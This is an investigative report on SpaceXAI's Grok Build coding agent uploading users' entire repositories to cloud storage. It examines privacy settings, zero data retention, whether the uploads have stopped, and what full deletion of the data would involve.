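SpaceXAI has a better argument on retention. According to Arize, Anthropic keeps data from its consumer plans for 30 days if the user turns off training, and for up to five years in de-identified form if training is on. A coding agent that keeps nothing from individual users by default would be stricter. SpaceXAI also says that it applies zero data retention to business customers by default, whereas Anthropic enables it on request and OpenAI requires an approval process.

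When Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, it began keeping user data from them for 30 days to "support our safety work", even though several business customers had zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements. Axios mentions this as another case in which an AI company has faced questions about customer data. The comparison helps SpaceXAI's argument, because SpaceXAI maintains that it has never retained code from a ZDR customer.

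The two cases differ, though, because Anthropic gave a purpose and a time limit for keeping data from the use of two particular models, while SpaceXAI kept copies of projects that included files its model had never read and has not said how long it kept them. SpaceXAI also has an advantage on retention only if its servers now handle data as the company promises, which nobody can confirm by watching the traffic from a user's computer.

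### Why whole repositories?

Musk's remark is an argument for keeping some data, but it does not explain why Grok Build copied entire projects and their history from ordinary users by default, before any of them had reported a fault. Willison, writing a few hours after the 15 July statement, had still seen no official explanation. According to CyberInsider, the company had not published an advisory saying exactly what it uploaded or kept, and had not said whether it would notify the people affected.

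One commenter on cereblab's analysis asked whether the entire thing had to be a mistake. The uploading itself is very unlikely to have been one, because it took a lot of work to build. Somebody wrote code that split large uploads into parts, checked which files the server already had, and made new copies of the project on each turn.

Leaving it on for the public may still have been a mistake. Developers sometimes build a diagnostic tool for colleagues or a few invited testers and then ship it to everyone else with the same settings. This would fit both Musk's explanation and the company's emphasis on the early beta, but SpaceXAI has not said this happened. Orosz asks whether anyone on the teams that wrote the uploader warned that developers would find it unacceptable, and why the company approved it without asking users to opt in. SpaceXAI has not publicly answered either question.

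## Whether users' privacy settings were respected

SpaceXAI and its critics seem to contradict each other on whether the company respected users' privacy settings. In the 15 July statement reproduced by Slashdot, the company said that users "have always had the ability to disable data upload in the CLI", and that it had respected this choice. TNW reported that the privacy toggle meant to prevent data transmission "did nothing".

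Both claims can be largely true because they concern different settings. The toggle in the user's account on the Grok website did not stop the uploads, but settings in a configuration file on the user's computer did. Most subscribers had no reason to look there.

### Sending, retention and training

A privacy setting may stop code from leaving the user's computer, stop the company from keeping the code after the request is finished, or stop the company from training models on it.

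A company cannot keep data it never received, and it cannot train on data without keeping it for at least a short time. A switch that stops data from being sent therefore also prevents retention and training, but one that stops training may not affect whether data is sent or kept.

Suppose a developer asks Grok Build to fix a function in a 300-file project, and the agent opens five files. Those five must reach the model whatever the privacy settings are. If retention is off, the server should discard them after answering. If only training is off, the company may still keep them, for instance to investigate faults. The model does not need the other 295 files, but only a control on what gets uploaded will stop them from leaving the developer's machine.

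Sending and retention are harder to separate in the storage channel. A prompt has to go to the server to get an answer, even if the server keeps nothing, but there is little reason to send a file to a storage bucket except to keep it. So one might expect a program to stop these uploads when the user turns retention off. It could instead keep sending the files and have the server discard them, but the user would then have to trust the company to do so.

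### The "Improve the model" switch

The "Improve the model" option is in the data settings on grok.com. According to cereblab, opting out applied only to future data, and the site's Private Chat mode opted users out automatically.

cereblab had turned the switch off before the test that recovered the first repository bundle. The program also asked the company's server for its settings during that test, and the reply still contained `trace_upload_enabled: true` and `upload_enabled: true`. The program had therefore not simply missed a change in its instructions. The server was still sending it permission to upload.

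The "improve the model" switch governed training, as its name suggests. SpaceXAI's later documentation describes the same role for the switch in Build mode, a separate tool for making apps on the Grok website. According to *Security*, a page the company last updated in October 2026 under the name SpaceXSI, it retains Build mode sessions so that people can return to their apps. The switch determines whether it may also use those sessions to improve its products and models.

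TNW's statement that the switch "did nothing" is accurate about the uploads but goes too far overall. The switch may have kept users' code out of training, and a traffic capture cannot show whether it did. Still, The Hacker News calls it the setting most developers would reach for, and someone who had turned it off could reasonably have been surprised that the company was still collecting entire projects.

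### The /privacy command

SpaceXAI had recommended the `/privacy` command to individual users on 13 July, but cereblab concluded from a traffic test that the command controlled data retention but did not stop data from being sent.

CBINEWS reports that cereblab objected to the company's advice, saying it was misleading to present `/privacy` as the remedy when the uploads had stopped because of a server setting that applied to everyone, whether or not they had opted out. cereblab also described the command as a per-session switch and argued that the default should have been off and that developers should not have to opt out every time they used the program.

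Another commenter on cereblab's analysis, Dhravya, used Claude Code to examine the program and found that `/privacy` changed `codingDataRetentionOptOut`. This was separate from `trace_upload_enabled`, the server setting for uploads, and Dhravya was unsure whether changing one would change the other. Dhravya also said the command controlled whether data was used for training, whereas cereblab and the company said it controlled data retention.

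The company's later code suggests that `/privacy` covers both retention and training. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), a list of changes from a site that tracks software releases, describes the version of 28 July. In that version, `/privacy` opens a setting labelled "Coding data, retention, and training" and does not change the telemetry and `trace_upload` settings. This supports cereblab's conclusion that the command does not control whether data is sent, at least for the later version.

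cereblab reports testing `/privacy` after publishing the analysis, when the company had already turned off repository uploads or was about to. If uploads were already off, the test could show that the program still sent its ordinary traffic, but not whether `/privacy` would have stopped a repository upload in June.

It is also unclear how long the `/privacy` command had existed. cereblab wrote on 14 July that xAI had added it since the analysis came out. Dhravya and wetlink were both discussing it on 13 July, so it may already have been in the program, but neither said it was there at the launch in May. SpaceXAI's use of "always" is therefore doubtful if it meant that users could disable uploads with `/privacy`, but easier to defend if it meant the local settings.

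### Local settings for telemetry and repository uploads

Grok Build reads `config.toml`, a file in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. Users could add settings there to stop both kinds of upload on the storage channel. Setting `disable_codebase_upload` to true blocked repository copies. Setting `telemetry` and `trace_upload` to false turned off the session archives, which could contain the text of files the agent had read.

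Users could also control telemetry through environment variables, values that a program inherits from the terminal where it starts. wetlink tried to force uploads on with one while leaving `disable_codebase_upload` set to true in the file. The program logged that it had skipped the repository upload, and nothing new entered the queue.

Testing the local setting required forcing uploads on. The company's server had already paused uploads, so the program would otherwise have uploaded nothing whether or not the setting worked. The result comes from the program's own log rather than captured traffic, but an upload that never enters the queue is unlikely to reach the server.

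wetlink first reported that the program ignored the `telemetry` and `trace_upload` lines in the file, then corrected this in a second comment. Telemetry environment variables had still been set during the test, and they took priority over the file. With those variables removed, the log showed that the program followed the file and kept the uploads off.

In the corrected order, environment variables override the file, and the file overrides the company's server. If a user has set `trace_upload` to false in the file but the server sends true, the session archives stay on the machine. If the user also has a forgotten environment variable that turns uploads on, the archives are uploaded. `disable_codebase_upload` is outside this order and blocks repository copies in either case.

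Dhravya's account differs slightly in that `trace_upload_enabled` controls both archives and repository copies. A cautious user would have changed all the settings, as wetlink's published hardening script does. wetlink also advised rerunning its checks after every update, because Grok Build updates itself and a new version could handle the settings differently.

These tests are the best support for SpaceXAI's claim. cereblab had acknowledged that some configuration might stop the uploads, and wetlink found one that worked in the same version. wetlink says the program's configuration guide also listed `telemetry` and `trace_upload`, so those settings were not secret, but does not mention finding `disable_codebase_upload` there. Nobody has published a similar test of the versions released in May.

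Other local controls offered less privacy than a user might have assumed. The company's 28 June guide for businesses, copied in Tech Dev Notes (2026), describes permission rules that restrict what the model may ask the program to do. A rule against reading a file would apply to the model, but nothing indicates that it would also apply to the uploader. Without such a rule, the program approved file reads automatically in every mode, so the agent could open a .env file without prompting the user.

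Leaving a file out of Git did not necessarily stop the agent from reading it either. xAI's *Reference*, the company's online list of Grok Build settings, lists `respect_gitignore` as off by default, so the agent's search and reading tools can open ignored files.

### Zero data retention

ZDR governs what the company keeps. According to the June guide, a ZDR team's prompts and file contents still went to SpaceXAI's servers, but under a separate service identity that skipped logging. The company promised to keep no prompts, code or responses "at the inference layer" (the systems that run the model).

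That wording alone would not rule out copies in a storage bucket, because the storage channel did not deliver files to the model. But the guide also promised zero retention whenever a ZDR team used Grok Build, and the company's July statement explicitly covered code and traces, so the promise was broad enough to include repository copies. It is unknown whether Grok Build sent such copies for ZDR teams, because nobody has published a capture taken from a ZDR account before the uploads stopped.

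It is also unclear who had ZDR. SpaceXAI's assurance that API-key use respected ZDR could mean that the company kept nothing from anyone using a key, or only that it honoured ZDR for teams that had turned it on. The October page supports the second reading, at least for the API in general. By default, the company stores API requests and responses for 30 days to investigate misuse, exempting only ZDR teams. It says it does not train on this data without explicit permission.

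The company's July statement described ZDR as the default for enterprise customers. By October, a team administrator could turn it on in the company's web console, but the company advised most customers not to because it disables features that depend on stored data. Customers with a negotiated enterprise agreement may have separate terms. A small firm that paid for a team account may therefore not have had ZDR in June. API users can check their current status in the `x-zero-data-retention` response header, which shows the setting but not what the company has stored.

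### Four users compared

The table shows what would have happened to the repositories of four users who ran Grok Build 0.2.93 before the company turned uploads off. The third user has set `disable_codebase_upload` to true and both telemetry settings to false, with no environment variables overriding them.

| User | Repository sent? | Repository kept? | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber with default settings | Yes | Yes, by default | Policy allowed it; no evidence that it happened |
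| Subscriber with "Improve the model" off | Yes | Probably | The opt-out should have prevented it; outsiders cannot check |
| Subscriber with edited local settings | No, judging by wetlink's log | No copy to keep | No copy to use |
| ZDR team | Unknown | No, according to SpaceXAI | No, if the company kept nothing |

The third user's program would still have sent the model the files the agent opened, but the rest of the project would have stayed on the machine, as SpaceXAI's statement implies.

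The second user has the strongest complaint, having used a privacy control and still had the entire repository uploaded. There is no evidence that SpaceXAI overrode a setting designed to stop uploads. But Musk's assurance that "your privacy settings are always respected", which Gergely Orosz quotes, would mislead this user about what the setting had done.

### What users were told

An opt-out is of little use to people who do not know there is anything to opt out of. Orosz writes that developers were neither asked to agree to the uploads nor told about them. The company's documentation from two weeks before the discovery largely supports him.

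Tech Dev Notes' *Getting Started* (2026), a copy of the introductory page from 28 June, has the user install the program, open a project folder, type `grok` and log in through a browser. Its suggested first prompts include "Explain this repo." None of these steps includes a prompt to accept or refuse an upload of the repository.

The guide for businesses was far more detailed, yet it did not mention sending a copy of the repository to storage. It described six phases of a session, from the user's prompt to the session's end. According to the guide, file contents went to the model with the prompt, tools ran on the user's machine, and the session history stayed in a local folder.

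The guide's network instructions would not have helped an administrator block the uploads either. They listed `storage.googleapis.com` only as a backup source for downloading the program, although cereblab saw repository data going there in the 3 GB test whose log was lost. The uploads that cereblab did record went to `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`. The guide listed this address as essential because the program also used it to reach the model and fetch its settings, so blocking every optional address would still have left the storage channel open.

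The guide may have been accurate for businesses with ZDR, but it was also written for other customers. Some of its promises were specifically for ZDR organisations, so a careful reader could have inferred that the company might keep other customers' code. Even that reader would have had no reason to expect the company to copy files the agent had never opened.

In SpaceXAI's favour, the guide explained how administrators could turn off telemetry in `requirements.toml`, which took priority over users' own settings, environment variables and the company's server. But few readers would have taken "telemetry" to include their source code.

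SpaceXAI's privacy policy gives it broad permission to use data to improve its models, but a programmer could not tell from that permission that Grok Build would collect a project's whole history. The company could still argue that users had agreed to the policy and to its terms of service. cereblab found no mention of the uploads in the setup materials, but allows that another company document might have described them.

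The documentation improved after the incident. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) records that on 28 July the company added a section on Grok Build to its security FAQ, covering ZDR, `/privacy` and a new consent screen. According to the October version, the company uses the screen to ask users to let it retain data "to improve the product and model". The screen is an improvement because users are now asked about retention when they use the program.

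But the question combines retention with training. A developer might let engineers keep a failed session for debugging but not want the company to train on it, and the page describes no separate choice for that. The stated purpose is also broader than debugging, the reason Musk gave for keeping data. The online settings reference is less helpful to users who want to control whether data is sent, because it has no entries for `telemetry`, `trace_upload` or `disable_codebase_upload`.

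## Whether the uploads have stopped for good

Grok Build stopped copying whole repositories on 12 or 13 July, and there is no evidence that it has started again. But SpaceXAI stopped it with a setting on its own servers, which it could reverse at any time. The source code the company published on 15 July suggests a firmer stop, but outsiders cannot confirm that the program people install is built from that code. No one appears to have published a recording of the traffic from a version released since July.

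### How a server changes an installed program

The installed Grok Build program already contains the code for copying a repository. When it runs, it fetches its settings from the company's server and skips the copy if `disable_codebase_upload` is true.

Many software companies use flags like this to try a feature on a few customers before releasing it to everyone, or to turn off a faulty one without waiting for people to install an update. In July the flag protected even users who had never heard of the uploads.

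But a company can turn a feature back on just as quickly, without releasing a new version that people might notice. A server can also send different settings to different accounts, so a test on one account does not show what is happening on the others.

### The evidence of 13 July

After the switch-off, cereblab ran the same 0.2.93 program six more times and saw no uploads on the storage channel, according to The Hacker News. The server's reply contained `disable_codebase_upload: true` and now gave `trace_upload_enabled`, which controls the session archives, as false instead of true, as in the earlier capture. SpaceXAI had therefore turned off both kinds of upload. Since the program was the same, the new settings almost certainly explain the difference.

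Other people saw the change too. The developer Peter Dedene reported that the server returned the same flag for a different account. His report adds to wetlink's comment about a second machine, posted under cereblab's analysis. Gergely Orosz reported that Wes Eklund, the Amazon engineer who had objected to Musk about the uploads, had been tracking them and saw them stop when the flag changed.

cereblab's statement in CBINEWS that the switch applied to everyone is probably right, since SpaceXAI had little to gain from leaving it on for some users in the middle of a scandal. But a handful of accounts cannot prove it, and The Hacker News noted that the company had not confirmed that the change reached every account or was permanent.

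The flag also left the uploader working. When the Chinese blogger forced uploads on after the switch-off, the company's storage server apparently still accepted the files. SpaceXAI could have had the server refuse uploads, which would have protected people even if an old version of the program tried to send files.

### The upload code in version 0.2.99

Updating the program did not remove the uploader at first. The Hacker News cites a separate analysis of version 0.2.99, which found that the upload code was still in the program, disabled only by the server flag. The analysis is probably Eklund's, since Orosz links to one by Eklund and writes that the code for sending local files to the server remained in later updates.

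The finding covers a newer version than cereblab's retests, which all used 0.2.93. Users who had installed the newer version might have assumed that it contained a permanent fix, but they were still relying on the company not to change the flag.

It is weak evidence that SpaceXAI planned to resume the uploads, though. Version 0.2.99 was out by 14 July, so the company may have built it before cereblab published, or had only a day or two to change it. Removing a component from a large program takes longer than changing a setting, so a company in a hurry would sensibly change the setting first. SpaceXAI's actions in the following weeks are better evidence of its plans.

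### Altman's comment and the source release

Orosz reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly called the uploads "concerning". OpenAI had already published the source code of Codex, so outsiders could check it for a hidden uploader. A few hours after Altman's comment, Musk promised to publish Grok Build's code as well.

Orosz believes Altman's remark prompted the promise. The timing fits, but Musk also wanted to regain the trust of angry customers. SpaceXAI released the code within a day or two, so the security check Musk had promised to do first must have been quick.

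The release showed other signs of haste. Orosz quotes the engineer Elliot Arledge, who found that the automated tests supplied with the code would not compile and produced more than 190 errors. After Arledge repaired the tests, 24,663 passed and 28 failed. He asked whether anyone at the company had tried to run the code before releasing it.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets people change their own copies of the code, but SpaceXAI states in its readme file that it does not accept outside contributions, contrary to CyberInsider's report that developers could "contribute improvements". SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed 5,018 of these copies by 10 September, when the company was still updating the original.

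### What the published code contains

SpaceXAI told readers in *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) that they could "see exactly how it works". It listed the main parts of the release: the loop that runs the agent, its tools, the terminal interface and the system for adding extensions. The list leaves out the uploader, the part many readers would have wanted to check.

Willison looked for it within hours, with Claude Code's help. He counted 844,530 lines of Rust code, excluding blank lines and comments, of which only about 3% appeared to come from other projects. The size is not suspicious, since Codex is larger at 950,933 lines. But so much code limits what a quick inspection can find. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read all the code.

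Willison found that some of the old upload code remained. One file, `gcs.rs`, contained code for sending data to a Google Cloud Storage bucket. In another, `trace.rs`, the function `upload_session_state()` no longer uploaded anything and always returned the error `session_state_upload_unavailable`.

The fixed error is a stronger barrier than a server flag. SpaceXAI could change a flag from its server, but it would have to distribute a new version to make this function return anything else. Huxiu describes the same error but concludes that the company could turn the feature back on without an update. That was true of versions 0.2.93 and 0.2.99, but it does not follow for this function in the published code. The function's name suggests that it handled session archives, so the error alone does not show that SpaceXAI had disabled repository copies in the same way.

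Willison could not tell when SpaceXAI had made the change, because the company released the code as a single commit, without its earlier Git history. That history might have shown when developers wrote the uploader, what reasons they gave in their notes, and whether they disabled it before cereblab's report or just before the code was published.

### From the source code to the installed program

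Most people install a ready-made program instead of building their own from the code on GitHub. SpaceXAI compiles that program, meaning it translates the source code into instructions a computer can execute. The readme says the company keeps its working code in an internal repository and periodically copies it to GitHub. The installed program could therefore contain code that the public copy lacks.

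Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026) records that the first public code was labelled 0.1.220-alpha.4, although people were already using 0.2.99. An update on 16 July changed the label to 0.2.101. The first label may have been out of date, or the first public code may have differed from the program people were using. Either way, Willison's finding about the source on 15 July does not show what was in the program on users' machines that day.

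SpaceXAI has since added a file called `SOURCE_REV`, which identifies the internal version it used to make the public copy. Users may be able to compare this identifier with one printed by the installed program. When cereblab checked the version number of 0.2.93, the program also printed `f00f96316d4b`, which looks like the same kind of identifier. A match would mean the company claims that both came from the same code, but it would not prove the claim, because a program can print any identifier and outsiders cannot look it up in the internal repository.

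People can avoid this problem by compiling Grok Build themselves, but an automatic update may replace the version they compiled. The developer ImL1s disabled the updater that *Medley*, a modified version of Grok Build, inherited from SpaceXAI, explaining that it would replace Medley with the official program. Someone who compiles the original code should also disable the updater, or they may end up running a different program from the one they inspected.

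### Versions since July

The code has changed considerably since Willison read it. The Stochastic Parrot searched a later copy for its 4 October article and found no mention of `disable_codebase_upload` or "git bundle". The function for uploading session archives still returned the fixed error. The simplest explanation is that the public code no longer contains the repository uploader and so needs no switch to disable it.

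A text search can miss upload code, however. Programmers often write a command and its arguments as separate pieces of text, so code that runs `git bundle` may never contain that exact phrase. The search would also miss an uploader that made compressed archives, like those in wetlink's log, if the uploader used a different name for the switch.

The flag is missing from the public code, so if the installed program matches that code, the `disable_codebase_upload` line that people added to their settings in July now does nothing. This is harmless while there is no repository uploader, but the line would not block a new one.

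Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026) describes a 4 September version that could still make "trace uploads" at the end of each turn. When someone runs a single task from a script, the program may stay open for about 150 seconds to finish them. The release notes do not describe the contents of these uploads or mention copying repositories.

This is hard to reconcile with a public function that always rejects session uploads. The uploads may use a different function, or the official program may include a working version that SpaceXAI leaves out of the public code. The waiting code could also be a leftover with nothing to send. If the uploads work, they may be limited to users who have agreed to let the company keep their data. Only a recording of the traffic could show which explanation is right.

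SpaceXAI may also still be able to change how the program behaves from its servers. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src d6a22a1aed70* (2026), which covers the 15 August source update, lists "managed remote settings" as one way to turn on the agent's memory of earlier sessions. Some of the program's behavior could therefore still be changed remotely, but these settings may come from a customer's administrator rather than SpaceXAI, and the notes do not connect them with uploads.

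Another feature restores saved work when a user resumes a remote session. According to eWeek's *Grok Build 1.0 Adds Full Command Previews as AI Agent Workflows Scale* (2026), version 1.0.0 restores the conversation by default and the code only if the user asks for it. The code must be stored somewhere, but eWeek does not say where or how much of a project it includes. This is worth investigating, but it is not evidence that the old uploads have returned, and the article describes the whole-repository transfer as stopped.

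The evidence on Grok Build since July consists of source code, release notes and press reports. It is consistent with the uploads having stopped, but it is less direct than the traffic captures that revealed them. The Stochastic Parrot's traffic tests in October covered only Grok Build's rivals.

### What would settle the matter

SpaceXAI could provide a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same program, byte for byte. Outsiders could then compare the SHA-256 hash of their own build with that of the official download. If the two matched, they would know that people were running the public code.

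The company has specified which version of the Rust compiler to use and supplied some of the other tools. But Arledge's account suggests that the company builds the program internally with Bazel, while outsiders use Cargo. Different build tools can produce different files from the same source, so a mismatch today would not show that SpaceXAI had hidden anything. The comparison would mean little unless the company published its full build instructions.

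Each kind of check would still leave a gap:

| Check | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | Whether the public code can copy a repository | Differences from the installed program |
| Comparing a reproducible build | Whether the installed program matches the source | How the server's settings affect it |
| Recording the traffic | What one version sends from one account | Other accounts and later changes |

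The first two checks would be strongest together. If the source had no code for copying repositories and the installed program matched the source, the company could not restart the copying with a server flag. The model, which runs on the company's servers, could still send the agent a command that uploaded a project. eWeek reports that permission prompts have shown the full script since version 1.0.0, so a user who read them could refuse, unless they had set the program to approve everything automatically.

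Recording the traffic is easier because it does not need the company's help. A researcher could repeat cereblab's read-nothing test on a current version, then try an ordinary coding task. The tests should cover free, paid and business accounts, both with and without consent to data retention. The researcher would need to unpack any compressed uploads and keep recording for several minutes after the agent answers, because version 1.0.20 by default shows the answer without waiting for its uploads.

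The tests would also have to continue. SpaceXAI updated the program from version 1.0.0 on 7 August to 1.0.20 on 4 September, and the server can change settings between releases. An automated test could run after each update and at random times in between, and its recordings could be published so others could check them. A long series of clean results from different accounts would be good evidence that the uploads had stopped, but could not guarantee that the next version wouldn't resume them. Neither these tests nor the published source, which covers only the program on the user's machine, could show what had happened to the repositories already in the bucket.

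## What Musk promised and what full deletion would cover

In his post of 13 July, which Axios quotes, Musk promised that "all user data that was uploaded to SpaceXAI before now" would be "completely and utterly deleted". He added, "Zero anything whatsoever will remain." He called the deletion a precautionary measure. He gave no date and did not say which of the company's products or which kinds of copy it would cover.

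### Which data Musk meant

Taken literally, the pledge covers far more than Grok Build. SpaceXAI also runs the Grok chatbot, whose users send it questions, photos and documents. Deleting all of that would have erased the chat histories of people who had never used the coding agent, and few of them would have wanted that.

He was replying to a colleague's posts about Grok Build, so a narrower reading makes more sense, and the press read him that way. The Register, in the passage that Slashdot quotes, took him to mean "all data that Grok Build has ever stored", and TNW wrote of "all prior Grok Build user data".

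On 15 July, SpaceXAI said it was deleting "all coding data that was previously retained", which is narrower wording than Musk's. "Coding data" ordinarily includes source code, but not the photos and password database that one user reported seeing uploaded from a home directory. The company may use the term for everything Grok Build collects, since the setting behind the `/privacy` command is called `codingDataRetentionOptOut`, but it has not defined the term.

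Musk's pledge improved on the company's earlier offer, which required individual subscribers to run `/privacy` to have their synced data deleted. The pledge also covered people who had never heard of the command, or who had tried the program in May and removed it.

### Whether the deletion had happened

In its statement of 15 July, as Willison quotes it, SpaceXAI wrote that it was offering complete privacy "with all retained data deleted", which suggests that the deletion was finished. In the next paragraph it wrote "we are deleting all coding data", which suggests that the deletion was still going on. The company may have meant the first phrase to describe the situation after the deletion, so the safer reading is that the deletion was still under way.

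Axios has a similar mismatch between its headline and its article. The headline's wording, that SpaceXAI "wipes customer data", implies that the files were already gone, but the article reported only that the company said it would delete them.

The company's ordinary terms suggest how long deletion normally takes. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, records an xAI clause under which content is queued for deletion when a user requests it, and the process "may take up to 30 days". It also records a clause, apparently for business customers, that promises permanent deletion within 30 days of the end of a session, with exceptions. Neither clause sets a deadline for a mass deletion that the company itself decided on. If SpaceXAI started on 15 July and took up to 30 days, it would have finished by 14 August.

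### What happens when a company deletes a cloud file

Google's storage service keeps each file as an object in a bucket. When a customer deletes an object, the service by default retains it for seven days in case the deletion was a mistake, according to Google Cloud's documentation page *Soft delete*. The customer can extend this period to 90 days or turn the protection off. Nobody can read a soft-deleted object unless an administrator restores it.

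A customer who leaves soft delete on when deleting files cannot shorten the retention period afterwards, because a new policy applies only to later deletions. Deleting the whole bucket does not help, because Google keeps it for the same period and an administrator can restore it and recover its contents. If SpaceXAI used the default settings, the repositories stayed recoverable for a week after it deleted them.

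Object versioning, which a customer has to turn on, can keep files for much longer. According to Google Cloud's *Object Versioning*, an ordinary delete command then turns the current object into a "noncurrent" version. This version stays readable until somebody explicitly removes it, but it does not appear in a normal listing of the bucket. An engineer could delete every repository, see an empty listing and honestly report that the bucket was empty while all the files were still there. Turning versioning off does not remove the old versions. The engineer has to delete them by version number or set up a rule that deletes them, and soft delete then applies to them as well.

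Some companies must keep records for a fixed time, so Google lets customers set a retention policy that blocks deletion until an object reaches a certain age. According to Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock*, a customer can lock this policy, after which nobody can shorten or remove it. If SpaceXAI had locked a one-year policy on the bucket, a repository that arrived on 1 June 2026 would have had to stay until June 2027, whatever Musk promised. A lock would be an odd choice for debugging data, and nothing suggests that SpaceXAI used one. The company has not said whether it used versioning or changed the soft-delete period.

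Google also has to delete its own copies, because it spreads data across many disks, and sometimes several data centres, and makes daily, weekly and monthly backups. Google Cloud (2024) says deletion from working systems usually takes about two months, and commits to deleting everything, including backups, within about 180 days of the request. If SpaceXAI deleted everything on 15 July, the 180 days end on 11 January 2027. If it took another 30 days, they end on 10 February. Google's backups could therefore still hold some of the data in December 2026 even if SpaceXAI had done everything right.

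The backups pose little risk in practice. Google encrypts the data it stores, and in Cloud Storage it destroys the encryption keys for deleted data, which makes any leftover copies unreadable, perhaps well before the backups expire.

Mistakes by SpaceXAI, the customer, are more worrying, because Google deletes only what the customer tells it to. SpaceXAI could overlook a second bucket, for example, or the remains of an unfinished upload. In the 3 GB test, cereblab saw the program send pieces of the repository to a folder named `multipart`. A clean-up that looked only for complete bundles might miss those pieces.

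### One stored file, several users

The file addresses that cereblab captured suggest another complication, which is that identical data may be stored only once. They begin with the bucket's name, continue with `repo_changes_dedup/v2/supplemental/` and end in `sha256_` followed by a string of characters. "Dedup" is short for deduplication, the term for this kind of storage. The string appears to be a SHA-256 hash, the same kind of fingerprint that cereblab published for the program itself.

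Identical files have identical hashes, so a storage system can use the hash as the file's name. Before sending a file, the program checks whether the server already has an object with that name, and skips the upload if it does. cereblab's log of the 12 GB test includes one such check, a request to an address ending in `batch_exists`.

Suppose two colleagues run Grok Build on the same project. The program on one machine uploads a file called `billing.py`. The program on the other finds that the server already has the file and records only its address, so both people's saved sessions point to the same stored copy. If one of them asks the company to delete their data, the company cannot delete that copy while the other person's session still needs it. It has to count how many people still need each file and delete the file when the count reaches zero. An error in the count could leave the file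 in storage after both have asked for its removal.

A blanket deletion like the one Musk promised avoids this problem because the company can clear the whole folder without working out whose files are in it. Individual requests made through `/privacy` are harder to honour.

Users may have shared stored objects, but this is an inference. The published addresses contain no account name, but the company might have included something specific to each user in the hash. This method would also save little space with Git bundles, because two people's bundles usually differ even when they contain many of the same files. One file could therefore exist both as a separate object and inside several bundles.

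The company would also need to delete its lists of file names and hashes. The names can show how a project is organised, and anyone with a list and a copy of a file can hash the file and check whether a particular user had the same one.

### Following one key

Suppose that in March a developer committed a file containing the key to a payment service. She noticed the mistake the next day and deleted the file in a new commit, but she never replaced the key. Her software now reads it from a .env file that Git ignores. In early July she asked Grok Build 0.2.93 to correct a spelling mistake on a web page.

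The key would have left her computer in the git bundle, which included the March commit. CBINEWS reports that cereblab's test upload contained secrets deleted months earlier, though cereblab does not claim that much in its own analysis.

The session archive and the request to the model would have contained the key only if the agent had opened the .env file or looked through the old commits. Correcting a spelling mistake should not require either, though an agent may open more files than a task needs.

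| Possible copy of the key | Evidence that such copies existed | What removing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Git bundle | Documented: cereblab rebuilt a project and its history from a captured bundle | Deleting the bundle and any older versions of it |
| Session archive | Documented for secrets in files the agent had read | Deleting the archive and any older versions of it |
| Request to the model | Documented for secrets in files the agent had read | Nothing more, if the server discarded it after answering |
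| Log of that request | Possible: SpaceXAI kept data by default but has not listed what | Clearing the log, which may be outside the bucket |
| Separate object named by its hash | Possible: cereblab captured the addresses, but a usage limit stopped the upload | Deleting the object once no other user's data depends on it |
| Google's backups | Probable for a limited time, given how Google stores data | Waiting up to about 180 days, or destroying the encryption key |
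| Staff copies | Possible: no direct evidence | Searching laptops, test machines and internal messages |
| Training set | Possible: no direct evidence | Finding the key in every processed version of the data |

Staff copies may be the hardest to find. If SpaceXAI kept the data for debugging, as Musk said, some engineers presumably used it for that. An engineer looking into a failed session would probably copy the repository to a test machine, and might keep it there for later tests. The more the company used the data for debugging, the more of these copies probably exist. Emptying the bucket would not delete them.

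A copy of the code may also remain in Grok Build's upload queue on the developer's own disk, and deleting data from SpaceXAI's servers would not remove it.

### What a trained model would keep

Neither Musk nor the company mentioned training sets or models when they promised deletion. If SpaceXAI had trained a model on the repositories, deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned.

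Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting the text in its training data. Each file slightly changes many weights that other files also change, so the model has no separate part for each repository that engineers could find and delete. Once training is over, deleting the original files does not affect how well the model works.

Models mostly learn general patterns, but they can also memorise passages word for word, especially those that occur many times in the training data. A key that appears in a single commit is less likely to be memorised than a distinctive piece of a company's code. Git history raises the risk for such code if the training data includes every saved version of a file, because most of the text repeats from one version to the next.

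The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the data, which is expensive. Researchers have also developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, which change a finished model so that it no longer reproduces particular material. But it is hard to prove that the material is gone rather than just harder to extract.

There is still no evidence that SpaceXAI trained on these repositories, and it had little time to use them for Grok 4.5. The beta opened in mid-May, and Gergely Orosz says Grok 4.5 came out in the week before SpaceXAI published Grok Build's code. SpaceXAI had more time to use the data for later models. Prompt deletion in July would have kept the repositories out of those models, unless somebody had already copied them into a training set.

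xAI's disclosure record does little to settle people's doubts. The European addendum to its privacy policy lists user content among the data the company processes "to train more advanced models". Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI a score of zero on whether it tells users that it trains on data from their use of its products. Neither document specifically covers Grok Build's copies of users' repositories.

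### When a company has to keep evidence

The law can also prevent a company from deleting data as promised. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for destroying that evidence. SpaceXAI had some reason to expect a lawsuit. A commenter under cereblab's analysis, who reported leaked keys and stolen research, offered to pay for help in preparing evidence for court. The commenter also blamed other companies and supplied no proof, but lawyers have to take possible claims seriously before they know whether they have merit.

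Someone suing over the uploads would want to show what SpaceXAI had taken and who had opened it. The files in the bucket, which Musk had promised to delete, would be some of the best evidence, but keeping them would prolong the exposure that the person was suing over.

A company can limit the harm by moving the evidence to a separate store that only its lawyers can open. It can also ask the court or the other side to accept a record of file names, sizes, hashes and access logs in place of the files. Either course might be sensible, but would contradict Musk's promise that "zero anything whatsoever" would remain. Musk made no exception for legal duties, although xAI reserves the right in its European addendum to process user content to meet them. It is unknown whether SpaceXAI had to preserve any of the repositories.

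### What SpaceXAI has not disclosed

Axios set out the main gaps on 14 July, and the company's longer statement the next day did not fill them. SpaceXAI had not disclosed:

- how many users had their code uploaded
- which versions of Grok Build uploaded repositories, and so when the practice began
- how long the files stayed in storage
- who could open the files, and whether anyone did

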